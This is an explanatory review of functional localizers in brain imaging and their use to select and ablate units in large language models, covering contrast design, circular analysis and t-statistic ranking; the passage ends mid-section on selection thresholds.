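# Functional localizers from neuroscience applied to language models

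## Functional localizers in brain imaging

A functional localizer is a short brain-imaging experiment that finds the parts of one person's brain that respond more to a target kind of stimulus than to a matched control. To find the areas that process language, for example, researchers compare the brain's responses to sentences and to strings of made-up words. Vision scientists were using localizers by the 1990s, and others later built them for language, for reasoning about other people's beliefs, and for mental effort in general. Since 2024, researchers have run the same comparisons on large language models. They give a model both kinds of text, select the components whose responses differ most, and switch those components off to see what the model can no longer do. The reasoning behind this procedure and several objections to it come from the use of localizers on human brains.

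### What fMRI measures

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures neural activity indirectly, through its effect on blood flow. When neurons in part of the brain become more active, more oxygen-rich blood flows there over the next few seconds, which changes the magnetic signal the scanner detects. Every second or two, the scanner records one number for each voxel, a small box of tissue a few millimetres across. Saxe, Brett and Kanwisher (2006), in *Divide and conquer*, estimate that hundreds of thousands of neurons contribute to a single voxel's signal.

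A single voxel's signal value means little on its own, so researchers compare it between two conditions. They show a person blocks of condition A and blocks of condition B, and test at each voxel whether the signal is reliably higher during A. The pair of conditions is called a contrast.

Comparing brain scans across people is difficult because no two brains have the same shape. Researchers usually stretch each person's scan to fit a template brain and treat voxels with the same template coordinates as the same place. This aligns the overall shape of the brains but leaves many functional areas misaligned. For example, the primary visual cortex follows the same groove at the back of the brain in everyone, but when anatomists identified it under the microscope in ten brains after death, its template coordinates varied from person to person. If a voxel lies in a face-selective area in half of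 the participants and in a neighbouring object-selective area in the other half, the group average at that voxel will show a response to both faces and objects, although no single brain contains tissue that behaves that way. Saxe and colleagues illustrated the effect with the fusiform face area, a patch on the underside of the brain that responds strongly to faces. Its preference for faces was clearly stronger when researchers located the patch separately in each person than when they used one location for the whole group.

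### The language localizer

In *New Method for fMRI Investigations of Language*, Fedorenko, Hsieh and colleagues (2010) applied this individual approach to language. Earlier studies had reported that supposed language areas also responded to music, arithmetic and working memory, and the team suspected that averaging across people had produced some of the overlap. They scanned 37 native English speakers in three experiments.

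The target condition used sentences such as "the dog chased the cat all day long", and the control used lists of pronounceable non-words such as "boker desh he the driles ler cice fristy's". To make the lists, the team cut the content words of real sentences into syllables, changed a sound in any syllable that was an English word, joined the syllables into non-words of matching length, and shuffled these across sentences. They kept small grammatical words such as "he" and "the". Readers see letters and sound out similar syllables in both conditions, but only the sentences have content words with meanings and a structure that combines them. Subtracting the control response from the sentence response should therefore leave the areas that process word and sentence meaning.

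In the first experiment, participants simply read one word or non-word at a time. Sentences are more interesting than non-words, so greater alertness might have explained the result. To address this, the second experiment added a memory test after each string, asking whether a given word or non-word had just appeared. Non-words are harder to remember, so the control condition now took more effort, if anything, yet the activation maps still looked like those from the first experiment. The third experiment used new participants, who both read and listened. With the two main conditions, two scanning runs totalling 15 to 20 minutes are enough to map one person.

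The team then had to decide which patch in one brain corresponded to which patch in another. They did this in four steps, using 25 people and leaving out one run of each person's data:

1. They marked the voxels in each person that responded significantly more to sentences, and laid the 25 maps on top of one another. Even the voxels with the most overlap were active in only 18 of the 25 people.
2. An algorithm that grows regions outward from local peaks divided this overlap map into 180 partitions, which later papers call parcels.
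3. They kept the 16 parcels in which at least 20 of the 25 people had some active voxel.
4. Inside each parcel, they took each person's own significant voxels as that person's region.

The parcel is thus a shared search area, and the region inside it differs from person to person. Fedorenko and colleagues measured these regions' responses in the run they had left out. They required that the preference for sentences hold in that run, that sentences raise the signal above its level while people looked at a fixation cross, and that the preference recur in new people, in both reading and listening. Ten regions passed every test, and three more narrowly failed one. The team kept all thirteen, most of them in the left frontal and temporal lobes. In all thirteen, the difference between sentences and non-words was larger when the team defined the region for each person than when they defined it from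 the group. The fine pattern of voxels also differed between people. Between odd and even runs, it correlated at 0.52 on average within one person and at 0.10 between different people.

Laboratories have since changed the procedure. *Precision fMRI reveals that the language network exhibits adult-like left-hemispheric lateralization* (2026) follows what is now common practice. It uses parcels drawn from 220 adults and selects the 10% of voxels in each parcel with the highest t-values (the difference between conditions divided by its standard error), whether or not they pass a significance test. The paper cites evidence that this rule and a significance threshold pick out similar regions. Researchers have also dropped the angular gyrus, at the back of the original set, because its responses differ systematically from those of the other areas, as *The language network responds robustly to sentences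 across tasks* (2026) explains. The remaining frontal and temporal areas make up what neuroscientists call the language network.

Selecting a fixed share of voxels always returns some, even from a parcel where none prefer sentences, so evidence of a preference has to come from data not used in the selection. Some evidence suggests that 10% is a sensible cutoff. Belisle, Scott and Perrachione (2023), in *Language selectivity may be highly localized*, a conference abstract, ranked voxels in 24 adults by their preference for intelligible over garbled speech. The top tenth strongly preferred intelligible speech and had a stable pattern across runs. The preference fell steeply in the second tenth, and across the middle eight tenths the patterns in different runs were essentially unrelated. Findings about the top tenth are therefore a poor guide to the surrounding tissue. The choice of control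 may matter less than expected, at least for speech. Henderson, Belisle and colleagues (2026), in *Effective localization of high-level language with language-responsive fROIs*, also a conference abstract, found equally selective regions when they compared speech with rest.

### Why the test needs separate data

Leaving out a run, as Fedorenko's team did, protects against circular analysis, or double dipping, which is the error of using the same data both to choose what to look at and to measure it.

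Suppose that no voxel in a parcel actually prefers sentences, so the voxels' scores are pure noise, normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of one. The highest-scoring tenth of the voxels will still average about 1.75, and the highest-scoring hundredth about 2.67. A researcher who selects those voxels and plots their response from the same data will see a clear preference for sentences that does not exist. In a new run the noise is different, and the average for those voxels drops back to about zero. A milder form of this bias occurs when the effect is real, because a measured difference is the true difference plus noise, and choosing the largest measured differences favours voxels whose noise was positive.

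*Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* gives an example from single-neuron recordings. Researchers find that a treatment has no overall effect on a population of neurons, so they split the neurons by how active they were before the treatment. The less active neurons then appear to fire more and the more active ones to fire less, which random variation alone would produce. Saxe and colleagues called the brain-imaging version "voxel-sniffing", in which a researcher searches near an expected location for the voxel that best shows the predicted effect and then reports that voxel's response as the finding.

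Using separate data removes only this bias. If sentences held people's attention better than non-words, that difference would appear in every run, so the memory test in the second experiment was also necessary.

### Two other networks

Language areas in the frontal lobe lie beside parts of the multiple demand network, a set of frontal and parietal areas whose response rises as many kinds of task get harder. Fedorenko, Duncan and Kanwisher (2013), in *Broad domain generality in focal regions of frontal and parietal cortex*, found in individual brains that the same voxels in this network respond when people do arithmetic, hold information in working memory and suppress irrelevant information. Assem, Glasser and colleagues (2020), in *A Domain-General Cognitive Core Defined in Multimodally Parcellated Human Cortex*, used scans of 449 people to locate the network's core in ten areas per hemisphere.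 Group averaging can easily blend the language and multiple demand networks because they are neighbours, and the result would look like a language area that also responds during arithmetic.

The standard contrast for the multiple demand network uses no language in its main task. *The cerebellum specializes for language* (2026) describes a version in which squares light up in a three-by-four grid over four flashes. One square lights up per flash in the easy condition and two in the hard condition, so participants have to remember four or eight locations. They then pick the correct set from two options. Subtracting brain activity in the easy condition from activity in the hard condition identifies the areas that respond to difficulty.

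A third localizer finds the theory of mind network, the areas that respond when people reason about what others believe, want or intend. Participants read short stories about false beliefs. *Left-Hemisphere Cortical Language Regions Respond Equally to Observed Dialogue and Monologue* describes one in which a girl puts her shoes under the bed, her mother moves them while she is at school, and the girl comes home to look for them. The control stories are about outdated photographs, such as a picture of a boy with long hair who has since had it cut. Both kinds of story require the reader to distinguish the present state of the world from an older one, but only in the false-belief stories does someone believe the older version. *Taking common ground into account* reports that the contrast identifies the junction of the temporal and parietal lobes on both sides, the precuneus (on the inner surface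 of the parietal lobe) and the medial prefrontal cortex.

### What brain damage adds

A brain scan shows which areas respond during a task, but not which of them are necessary for it. To learn that, neuroscientists study people with brain damage, especially those with aphasia, the loss of language that often follows a stroke in the left hemisphere.

Some people with aphasia keep abilities that might seem to depend on language. *The Language Network Is Recruited but Not Required for Nonverbal Event Semantics* studied two people with global aphasia, the most severe form. The language network responds when healthy adults judge whether a pictured event is plausible, but the study concluded that people can make such judgements without it. Mental arithmetic does not engage the language network in healthy people, and Varley and colleagues have documented people with aphasia who retain mathematical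 skills.

Such people are not typical. *Evaluation of the SWAN Game‐Based Approach to Re‐Building Numeracy Skills in Aphasia* (2026) reports that a high proportion of people with aphasia may have substantial trouble with numbers, from counting to reading numerals aloud. *Lesion-symptom mapping reveals differential relationships between language and precise versus approximate numeracy* (2025) notes that earlier case series consistently found the worst number deficits in global aphasia. The main conclusion still holds, because a large stroke can destroy neighbouring areas together, and a single person who calculates well without language is enough to show that the two abilities are separable.

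*Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment due to aphasia* makes a more direct challenge. It argues that the well-known cases of spared reasoning mostly involve people who have lost grammar but can still match single words to pictures and may still have inner speech. In the paper's own studies, such people also reasoned fairly well, but people with severe damage to core language, who could no longer produce meaningful speech, did poorly. There is strong evidence that arithmetic and some reasoning can survive the loss of grammar. It is less certain whether they can survive the loss of all language, because people with such complete losses are rare.

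### The dispute of 2006

By the mid-2000s localizers had become so common in vision research that some reviewers demanded them. Karl Friston, whose group in London had developed the most widely used software for whole-brain analysis, had a paper rejected after a reviewer asked for a separate localizer scan and for averages over the regions it found. He and several colleagues published a critique of localizers in *NeuroImage*. The defence by Saxe and colleagues appeared alongside it, and Friston and Henson (2006) replied in *Commentary on: Divide and conquer*.

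Both sides accepted that functional areas are in different places in different people, but they disagreed about how to handle this. Saxe's side recommended running a separate localizer scan and averaging over all the voxels it selected. Friston's side wanted to include the localizing comparison in the main experiment, as one factor of a factorial design (a design that includes every combination of the conditions). Researchers would use that factor to narrow the search, then report the individual voxels where the effect of interest appeared.

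The first dispute was about statistical power. A whole-brain analysis tests tens of thousands of voxels and needs a severe correction for chance findings, whereas a localizer reduces the number of tests to a handful. Saxe and colleagues gave the example of a region that responds to pictures of bodies, and responds slightly more to body parts seen from another person's viewpoint than from one's own. A whole-brain analysis of twelve people did not detect this difference, but the localizer approach did, and a second laboratory also found it with different stimuli and a different scanner. Friston and Henson called the claim about power "nonsense", since the gain comes from searching a smaller volume and anyone can restrict a whole-brain analysis to that volume. They were right about the source of the gain, but researchers still have to choose the volume, and a localizer lets them choose it separately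 for each person if areas vary in position between people.

They also argued that a separate scan wastes data. In a factorial design, the effect used to find the voxels and the effect under test can be statistically independent even when both come from the same measurements, just as the sum of two independent, normally distributed numbers of equal variance is independent of their difference. Saxe and colleagues objected that the estimate of the localizing effect itself stays biased. In their example, researchers had used pictures of scenes to find a place-selective region and then asked whether the furniture or the layout of a room drove its response. Empty rooms produced as strong a response as furnished ones, but the researchers needed a new measurement of the response to furnished rooms to show this. Friston and Henson answered that nobody would use an effect to constrain its own search.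 A factorial design is enough for testing a second effect, but the size of the localizing effect must be measured in other data.

The critics' other objections have held up better. Averaging over a region gives an unbiased estimate of its response only if the whole region responds alike. A study of one region cannot show that an effect is specific to that region, because the same effect may occur elsewhere. A region found with one task may also behave differently during another. Saxe and her colleagues conceded much of this and recommended comparing several regions, adding whole-brain analyses and testing for finer structure inside each region.

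Functional regions of interest are still in use, although Friston and Henson expected them to disappear. *An efficient multifunction fMRI localizer for high-level visual, auditory, and cognitive regions* (2025) presents a single procedure for locating many regions, and *A 3.5-minute-long reading-based fMRI localizer for the language network* (2026) shortens the language version by showing the words faster. In *Subject-specific Functional ROIs Enhance Reliability in Language FMRI*, Kube, Thomas and colleagues (2025) tested a German version for planning brain surgery. Some evidence supports the critics' concern about reliability. *Consistency and variability in functional localisers* (2009) found surprisingly low agreement between repeated localizers for words and objects in the same person, and recommended collecting more data and, as Friston had, using factorial designs.

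### Transformers in brief

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The length of that list is the model's hidden dimension. The vectors then pass through a stack of blocks with the same design, and the model uses the last vector to compute a probability for every possible next token.

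A block does not replace the vector it receives. It computes a change and adds it, so each token has a running vector that every block reads from and adds to, known as the residual stream. The addition happens twice per block. Leaving out some rescaling, if x is the vector that enters the block and y the vector that leaves it, then

x′ = x + Attention(x)

y = x′ + MLP(x′)

The attention part brings in information from earlier tokens. The feed-forward part, or MLP ("multilayer perceptron"), works on each token separately. It multiplies the token's vector by a matrix to get a longer list of numbers, applies a simple non-linear function to each number, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return to the original length. The elements of the longer list are the MLP neurons.

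The main localizer studies of language models select among units. A unit is one coordinate of y, the output of one block, not an MLP neuron. A model with 32 blocks and a hidden dimension of 4,096 has 32 × 4,096 = 131,072 units, so the top 1% is about 1,311 units. Because each block only adds to the residual stream, the same coordinate often has similar values in neighbouring blocks, so these units are far from independent measurements.

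Ablation means replacing the values of chosen units while the model runs, to see what the model can no longer do. The replacement may be zero, the unit's average over many texts, or its value on some other text. If a unit's value normally stays near 50, setting it to zero puts the model in a state that never occurs in ordinary use, and the damage may come more from that abnormal state than from lost information. Using the average reduces this problem. Ablation is the counterpart of a brain lesion, but experimenters can control it far better. A stroke destroys whatever tissue loses its blood supply, whereas an experimenter can switch off exactly the units that a localizer selected, restore them, and then switch off the same number of randomly chosen units for comparison.

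## Choosing the contrast

Switching off the units a localizer selects is informative only if the localizer selected the right ones. That depends mainly on the two sets of text the researcher compared, because any consistent difference between them, intended or not, can affect the selection.

### The subtraction assumption

The two conditions in a contrast trigger many of the same processes, such as recognising words or following an instruction. In *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) reason that subtracting one response from the other cancels the shared activity and leaves the activity specific to the process of interest. This works only if the target condition adds that process and changes nothing else.

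A simple formula shows what happens when something else does change. Suppose that the response r of unit i to a text s is a sum of contributions from the text's features:

rᵢ(s) = bᵢ + wᵢ₁f₁(s) + wᵢ₂f₂(s) + …

Here f₁ might be 1 for a meaningful sentence and 0 otherwise, and f₂ might be the number of tokens. Each weight w gives the strength of the unit's response to that feature, and b is a constant. Averaging over each condition and subtracting removes the constant:

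Dᵢ = wᵢ₁Δf₁ + wᵢ₂Δf₂ + …

Each Δf is the feature's average in the target condition minus its average in the control. In a perfect contrast, every Δf except the first is zero. Suppose the target texts are also ten tokens longer. A unit that rises by 0.2 per token but doesn't respond to meaning will show a difference of 2, while one that rises by 1 for meaning but doesn't respond to length will show a difference of 1. If both units are equally noisy, the localizer will rank the length-sensitive unit higher.

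Psychologists use "pure insertion" for the further assumption that a new process leaves the others unchanged. This assumption can also fail. Someone who understands a sentence can guess the next word and may recognise its letters more easily, so the visual response changes along with the language response. The formula would then need terms that multiply two features. Factorial designs, which Friston's side preferred in the 2006 dispute, can measure such interactions, but a single pair of conditions cannot.

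### Why a good match for people can be a poor match for a model

*How do functional localizers work?*, a guide from Fedorenko's laboratory (EvLab), states that the control in a language localizer should match the target in its perceptual features but lack meaning and structure. Sentences and non-word lists come close to meeting this rule for a human reader, because both consist of familiar letters and each item appears alone on the screen for the same time. Any remaining visual difference will mostly affect areas at the back of the brain, outside the parcels where researchers look for language regions.

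These safeguards do not carry over to a language model. The model receives tokens instead of letters, so two strings that look alike on a screen can be very different inputs. Researchers also usually rank every unit in every block, without parcels to limit the search. This includes units in early blocks, whose values depend heavily on the current token. The model has also learned to predict the next token, so the predictability of a text can affect activations throughout the model. Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026), in *On Emergent Social World Models*, warn that irrelevant surface differences between stimuli may affect models more than they affect people.

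Some problems with human subjects don't arise with language models. A model does not get bored by non-words or tired towards the end of a session, and an experimenter can run each text separately so that no stimulus influences the next. The memory test that Fedorenko's team added to rule out differences in alertness has no obvious use for a model.

### Sentences and non-words

In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) applied three contrasts from neuroscience to language models. For language, they compared 240 twelve-word sentences with 240 lists of twelve non-words, both taken from the human localizer. One sentence reads "to the directors the problem appeared a matter of intrigue or diplomacy", and one list begins "ot momp vo detlerence frot mogs".

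Twelve words and twelve non-words do not produce the same number of tokens. A tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, has a fixed vocabulary made up largely of frequent strings, so it will usually keep "problem" whole and break "detlerence" into pieces. AlKhamissi and colleagues therefore cut every input to at most 12 tokens. This makes the lengths similar, but if a non-word takes two and a half tokens on average, the model receives fewer than five of the twelve non-words and most of the sentence. The cut also changes which token is measured, because the team recorded activations at the last token for this contrast. That token is often at or near the end of a complete thought in a sentence, but it may be a fragment from the middle of a non-word in a shortened list.

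The sentences and lists also differ in vocabulary. Fedorenko's 2010 lists kept small grammatical words, but the list that AlKhamissi and colleagues print replaces even these. The words "to", "the", "a", "of" and "or" appear only in the sentence paired with it. They are among the most frequent tokens in English, so a unit that responds to common tokens could be mistaken for one that responds to language.

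Non-words are also much harder to predict. The usual measure is surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A token with a probability of one in eight has a surprisal of 3 bits, and one with a probability of one in 8,192 has 13. A model can narrow down the next word considerably after "a matter of", but much less after "ot momp vo".

It is debatable whether this last difference is a flaw in the contrast. Meaning and grammar make a sentence predictable, so a control that lacks both will normally be less predictable, for people as well as for models. But text can also be predictable without being language, as a repeating string of digits is, so researchers need a predictable, non-linguistic control to separate the effect of language from that of predictability. AlKhamissi and colleagues tested their selected units on several inputs, including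 C++ code with the same number of tokens as the sentences, and the units responded more to natural language. Code has a regular structure that makes many of its tokens easy to guess, so this result is evidence against predictability being the whole explanation. A stricter test would match the surprisal of the two kinds of text.

### Hard and easy sums

In the human version of the arithmetic localizer, participants see a problem followed by two possible answers. Hard problems are additions with results above 20, such as 18 + 5, and easy ones have results below 10, such as 4 + 2. AlKhamissi and colleagues used larger numbers for models. Their 100 hard problems use numbers between 100 and 200 and are equally likely to be additions or subtractions. Their 100 easy problems use numbers between 1 and 20. The paper gives "Solve 151 + 192?" as a hard example and "Solve 7 + 15?" as an easy one.

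The second example would have counted as hard in the human version because its result is 22. The two conditions may therefore differ less in difficulty than their names suggest, at least for a model that answers both kinds correctly almost every time. The label "hard" only describes the experimenter's expectation until researchers measure the model's accuracy, or the probability it assigns to the correct answer, on each set.

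Every number in a hard problem has three digits, while those in an easy problem have one or two. Some tokenizers give each digit its own token, so the hard example has nine digit tokens and the easy example five, counting the answers. Other tokenizers keep up to three digits together, which evens out the token count, but the tokens still differ, as "151" and "7" do. In either case, a unit that responds to the length or size of a number would respond differently to the two conditions even if it played no part in calculation.

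The prompts also contain the answers, as in "Answer: 343", so the model receives solved problems, whereas a person in the scanner has to solve them. The model may still work out the sum at the colon before the answer, because it predicts the next token at every position. But AlKhamissi and colleagues averaged activations over all the tokens, so the colon contributes only a small part of the measurement, and the digits of the problem and its answer contribute much of the rest.

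Even a contrast that isolated difficulty in arithmetic would not show that the units respond to difficulty in general. In the brain, Fedorenko, Duncan and Kanwisher had already found that the same voxels respond to several demanding tasks, which justified using a single task to find them. Jamaa and colleagues suggest broadening the localizer for models by adding multiplication, division, logic puzzles and memory problems.

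### False beliefs and outdated photographs

For theory of mind, AlKhamissi and colleagues used the human localizer's ten false-belief stories and ten false-photograph stories. Each prompt begins with the instructions given to people in the scanner, including which button to press for "true". The story comes next, followed by a statement to judge, the two options and the answer.

In one false-belief story, the Garcia family leaves a tied game early because they expect rain to postpone it. The rain stops while they are travelling, and the game ends 5-3. The accompanying statement, "The Garcia family arrives home believing the score is 5-3", is false. In a control story, books from the early 1900s describe a country's economic success shortly before a plague and a depression. Its statement, "Early 1900s novels portray the country as experiencing economic wealth", is true. The stories are meant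 to differ in that only the Garcias believe something outdated.

The two stories also differ in whether they name people, in subject matter, and in their use of verbs such as "expecting" and "believing". A unit that responds to personal names could therefore score highly even if it plays no role in reasoning about beliefs. Subject matter is a particular concern with only ten stories per condition, because one or two stories about sport or family life can noticeably shift the average.

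The answers are another possible source of bias. In the printed pair, the target ends in "False" and the control in "True". The balance across all twenty stories matters more than one pair, and small sets are easily unbalanced. If each answer were chosen by coin toss, the number of true answers in the two sets of ten would differ by three or more about 26% of the time. Such an imbalance would have little effect on an average over a long prompt, where the answer is one token among many, but it could dominate a measurement taken at the answer itself.

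Even for human participants, these stories are not perfectly matched. Callejas, Shulman and Corbetta (2011), in *False Belief vs. False Photographs*, cite evidence that the two kinds of story are not equally difficult, and say the contrast might measure working memory. But Dodell Feder (2010) found that the theory of mind network responds reliably across different stories about beliefs, so the human result does not depend on a few unusual items.

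The same paper tested whether other features of the stories could predict the response to each one. This method, called item analysis, is easy to apply to models. For example, if a unit tracks the number of tokens, its response should rise with length among the control stories alone, where no one holds a false belief. Ten stories are too few to test many features at once, but the 240 non-word lists and 100 easy sums would allow a much better test.

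### Closer matching and minimal pairs

The most direct remedy is to remove the unwanted differences from the stimuli. Researchers can choose sentences and non-word lists with the same number of tokens, so they don't have to shorten either, or use numbers of the same length in easy and hard sums, such as 100 + 100 and 178 + 167, where only the second requires carrying. But each extra requirement leaves fewer usable stimuli, and those that remain may be unusual, since sentences as hard for a model to predict as non-word lists would hardly be normal English.

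Tsvilodub and colleagues kept the story the same in some of their pairs and changed only the final question. In one, a player in a bargaining game means to offer half of 20 euros, but a glitch turns the offer into 1 euro and the other player rejects it. The target question asks what the second player believes, and the control question asks how much money he ends up with. Because a token can draw only on earlier tokens, the model's activations are identical in both conditions until the wording diverges. The story's vocabulary and length therefore cannot produce a difference on their own. But the model may already have inferred the player's belief while processing the story, in which case that activity is present in both conditions and the subtraction removes it.

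Minimal pairs are matched even more closely, differing in only one relevant detail, such as whether a sentence is grammatical. A false-belief story could be paired with a version in which the girl watches her mother move the shoes. The two stories would share almost all their words, but the reader could track the girl's belief in both, so the contrast would isolate the falseness of a belief more than the ability to represent one. A closer match generally removes more unwanted differences, but it may also remove part of the process the researcher wants to find.

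### Several controls and intermediate conditions

Instead of looking for one perfect control, researchers can use several imperfect ones. Photograph stories control for outdated information, and descriptions of people control for the presence of people. Tsvilodub and colleagues combined such comparisons with a rule from brain imaging, the minimum statistic. They calculated a t-statistic for every pairing of a target set j with a control set k, and gave each unit its lowest value:

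mᵢ = min over all j and k of tᵢ(target set j, control set k)

Suppose one unit has a t-statistic of 9 against photograph stories but only 1 against descriptions of people. The unit probably responds to people, so its score is the lower value, 1. A unit with values of 4 and 5 gets a score of 4 and ranks higher. If the researchers had merged the two control sets, the first unit might have ranked higher instead.

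This rule makes the selection less stable, since each unit's score depends on its weakest comparison and uses only part of the data. Tsvilodub and colleagues repeatedly selected units with 90% of the stimuli and tested them on the remaining 10%. The selected units still showed a significant difference in at least eight of ten rounds when they merged the sets, but in only five to seven when they used the minimum statistic. They compared the units selected by the two rules on two collections of stories, and 50% and 66% of the units were the same.

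Researchers can also require a unit to pass two different localizers. Jamaa and colleagues propose adding an existing contrast between 48 stories about physical or emotional pain and 48 versions of the same stories without the pain. Both versions have the same characters, so a unit that merely responds to people should fail this second test even if it passed the first. The requirement may also exclude units that respond to beliefs but not to suffering.

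Intermediate conditions help to identify which difference a unit responds to. AlKhamissi and colleagues used a design with four kinds of text:

| Condition | Real words | Sentence structure |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences | yes | yes |
| Scrambled words | yes | no |
| "Jabberwocky", such as "after the bonter melivered the perlen" | only grammatical words | yes |
| Scrambled Jabberwocky | only grammatical words | no |

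A unit that tracks word meaning should respond to sentences and scrambled words, and one that tracks structure should respond to sentences and Jabberwocky. Comparing sentences with scrambled words is especially useful for models because both use ordinary vocabulary and should break into similar numbers of tokens. The two still differ in predictability, since scrambling makes the next word harder to guess.

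Saxe and Powell (2006) built a similar series for social reasoning in *It's the thought that counts*. They located regions with the false-belief contrast, then measured those regions' responses to stories about a person's appearance, bodily sensations or thoughts. All three kinds of story involve a person, but only the last describes the content of a belief. A region that responds to people in general should respond to all three.

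EvLab advises using as few conditions as possible in a brain localizer, where each added condition takes scanning time. Running a few hundred more short texts through a language model takes little computation. More of the effort goes into writing the texts and deciding beforehand which response patterns would count for or against each explanation.

### More stimuli

A larger set of texts evens out accidental differences in subject matter between the conditions. It also makes it very unlikely that a unit will separate the conditions perfectly by chance. With ten texts per condition, a unit whose values were pure noise would have a one in 184,756 chance of responding more to every target text than to every control text, so a model with 131,072 such units would have an average of 0.7 that did.

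Adding more stimuli does not remove systematic differences between the target and control sets. If every target story has a person in it and no control story does, a thousand stories will have the same problem as ten. A larger set even makes it easier to mistake the result for a good one, because the standard error shrinks and the t-statistics of units that respond to the wrong feature grow along with the rest.

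Tsvilodub and colleagues used GPT-5 to write 100 new stories for each condition of four theory of mind localizers. Published stimuli may appear in a model's training data, and using new stories reduces that risk. To check that the new stories resembled the originals, the team converted both into numerical summaries of their meaning and plotted them together. The two sets overlapped in every condition except the descriptions of people, where the originals covered only physical appearance and the new ones covered more than that.

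The new stories have a weaker link to neuroscience because no one has tested them in a brain scanner. The team accepts that its results cannot directly support claims that models are organised like human brains. GPT-5 may also have phrased the target and control stories differently, in which case generating more of them would repeat the difference instead of averaging it out.

### Comparing with rest

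A researcher can also skip the control task and compare the target with rest, when the participant does nothing in particular. Henderson and colleagues compared the two approaches for spoken language and found that they identified equally selective regions, even though listening to speech differs from rest in hearing, attention and much else.

The team played people clear speech and speech degraded until it was unintelligible. They then selected the top 10% of voxels in each of 13 parcels, once by comparing clear speech with rest and once with degraded speech. The positions of the two sets of regions were equally stable from run to run. But regions chosen against rest responded more strongly overall in the temporal lobes and extended further up the side of the lobe, towards areas that process sound, while those chosen against degraded speech extended further down.

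Comparing language with rest shortens the scan and lets researchers reuse older data that lack a control task. It also helps with participants who respond unusually strongly to the control. Among matched controls, EvLab has found that comparing sentences with word lists or strings of letter-like shapes works about as well as comparing them with non-words, and so does comparing speech with foreign or backwards speech. These controls differ from language in different ways, so a single accidental difference is unlikely to explain the similar results.

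The choice of control matters more in a language model than in a brain. Brain researchers can use a loose comparison partly because the parcels already exclude most of the tissue that responds to sound or effort. Researchers cannot carry a search area like this over from one language model to another, because the thousandth coordinate in one model has no counterpart in a model trained separately. A language model also has no resting state, since it computes nothing without an input. The nearest substitutes are an almost empty prompt or an average over many kinds of text.

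## Measuring and selecting units

After choosing two sets of texts, researchers run the model on all of them, reduce each unit's activity to one number per text, and rank the units by how differently they respond to the two sets. Published studies follow this outline but differ at almost every step, and these differences affect which units they select.

### The procedure

AlKhamissi and colleagues established the procedure for language models, and Jamaa and colleagues later wrote out its formulas. In the version below, i is a unit and s is a text.

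1. Run the model on each text separately and record the output of every block at every token.
2. Pool each unit's values over the tokens of a text to get a single response, rᵢ(s). This is either the value at the last token or the average over all tokens.
3. For the n target texts, calculate the mean of unit i's responses, Aᵢ, and their standard deviation, uᵢ. Do the same for the m control texts to get Bᵢ and vᵢ.
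4. Calculate the unit's Welch t-statistic, tᵢ = (Aᵢ − Bᵢ) / √(uᵢ²/n + vᵢ²/m).
5. Rank all units by tᵢ and keep the k highest.
6. Choose one or more control sets of k other units, for example at random.
7. Ablate the selected units, test the model on a task, and restore them. Repeat with each control set and compare the losses.

The top of the fraction in step 4 is the difference between the unit's average responses to sentences and to non-words. The bottom is the standard error, an estimate of how much that difference would vary if the researchers drew new texts of the same kinds. Welch's formula gives each condition its own standard deviation, so it still works if a unit's responses vary more for non-words than for sentences.

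Dividing by the standard error puts all units on a common scale. If one unit's values are ten times larger than another's but follow the same pattern, both get the same t. But a unit with only a tiny difference between conditions can rank highly if its values hardly vary.

Step 5 produces a mask, a table with a 1 for every selected unit and a 0 for every other unit. According to the README for the code that AlKhamissi and colleagues released, the program saves this mask for reuse, and a separate script generates text with the selected units ablated.

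### A worked example

A model with 32 blocks and a hidden dimension of 4,096, such as the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, has 131,072 units. For a 12-token sentence, step 1 records 1,572,864 numbers, and pooling reduces them to one per unit. Rounded down, 1% of the units is 1,310, and 0.125%, the smallest share that AlKhamissi and colleagues ablated, is 163.

Take an invented unit with a mean response of 0.80 to sentences and 0.65 to non-word lists, and standard deviations of 0.30 and 0.35. With 240 texts per condition, as in the language localizer,

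t = (0.80 − 0.65) / √(0.30²/240 + 0.35²/240) = 0.15 / 0.0298 ≈ 5.0

With only 10 texts per condition, as in the theory of mind localizer, the same means and standard deviations give

t = (0.80 − 0.65) / √(0.30²/10 + 0.35²/10) = 0.15 / 0.146 ≈ 1.0

The unit prefers sentences by the same amount in both cases, but the larger sample gives much stronger evidence of it. If the unit had no real preference, a t-value at least as extreme as the larger sample's would occur less than once in a million tests, and one at least as extreme as the smaller sample's would occur about once in three. So t-values from localizers with different numbers of texts are not comparable.

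### What the ranking returns from noise

Step 5 returns k units even from pure noise, and selecting a fixed share of voxels in brain imaging has the same problem. In a model of the same size where no unit prefers either condition, about 5% of the units (6,554) would still pass a test at p = 0.05, and half of those (3,277) would appear to prefer the target. The top 1% would be the 1,310 units with the highest t-values, so every selected unit would look significant on its own. With a large set of texts, their t-values would start at about 2.3.

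In this model, the highest of 131,072 independent chance values would usually be around 4.4, so the invented unit would stand out clearly with a t of 5.0. With a t of 1.0, it would rank below more than 20,000 units that have no preference. A small localizer can therefore miss real preferences and fill much of its selection with noise. AlKhamissi and colleagues found that the units from the theory of mind localizer were spread more widely across the blocks than those from the other two localizers, and suggested that the small number of stories might be the reason.

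Comparing units selected from separate data helps to tell a real contrast from noise. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units within large language models*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2026) ran localizers on grammatical sentences and their ungrammatical counterparts. As a check, they took only grammatical sentences, labelled half of them "ungrammatical", and selected the top 1% of units separately in two halves of the data. The two selections shared 1.03% of their units, close to the 1% expected by chance. With the true labels, the average overlap was at least 63% for every grammatical rule they studied. High overlap rules out noise, but the selected units could still be responding to a systematic difference between the stimuli other than grammaticality.

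### A fixed share or a significance threshold

Tsvilodub and colleagues kept only units that passed a significance test at p = 0.05, corrected for the number of tests, to avoid selecting a full 1% of units from noise. If more than 1% passed, they kept the 1% with the strongest responses.

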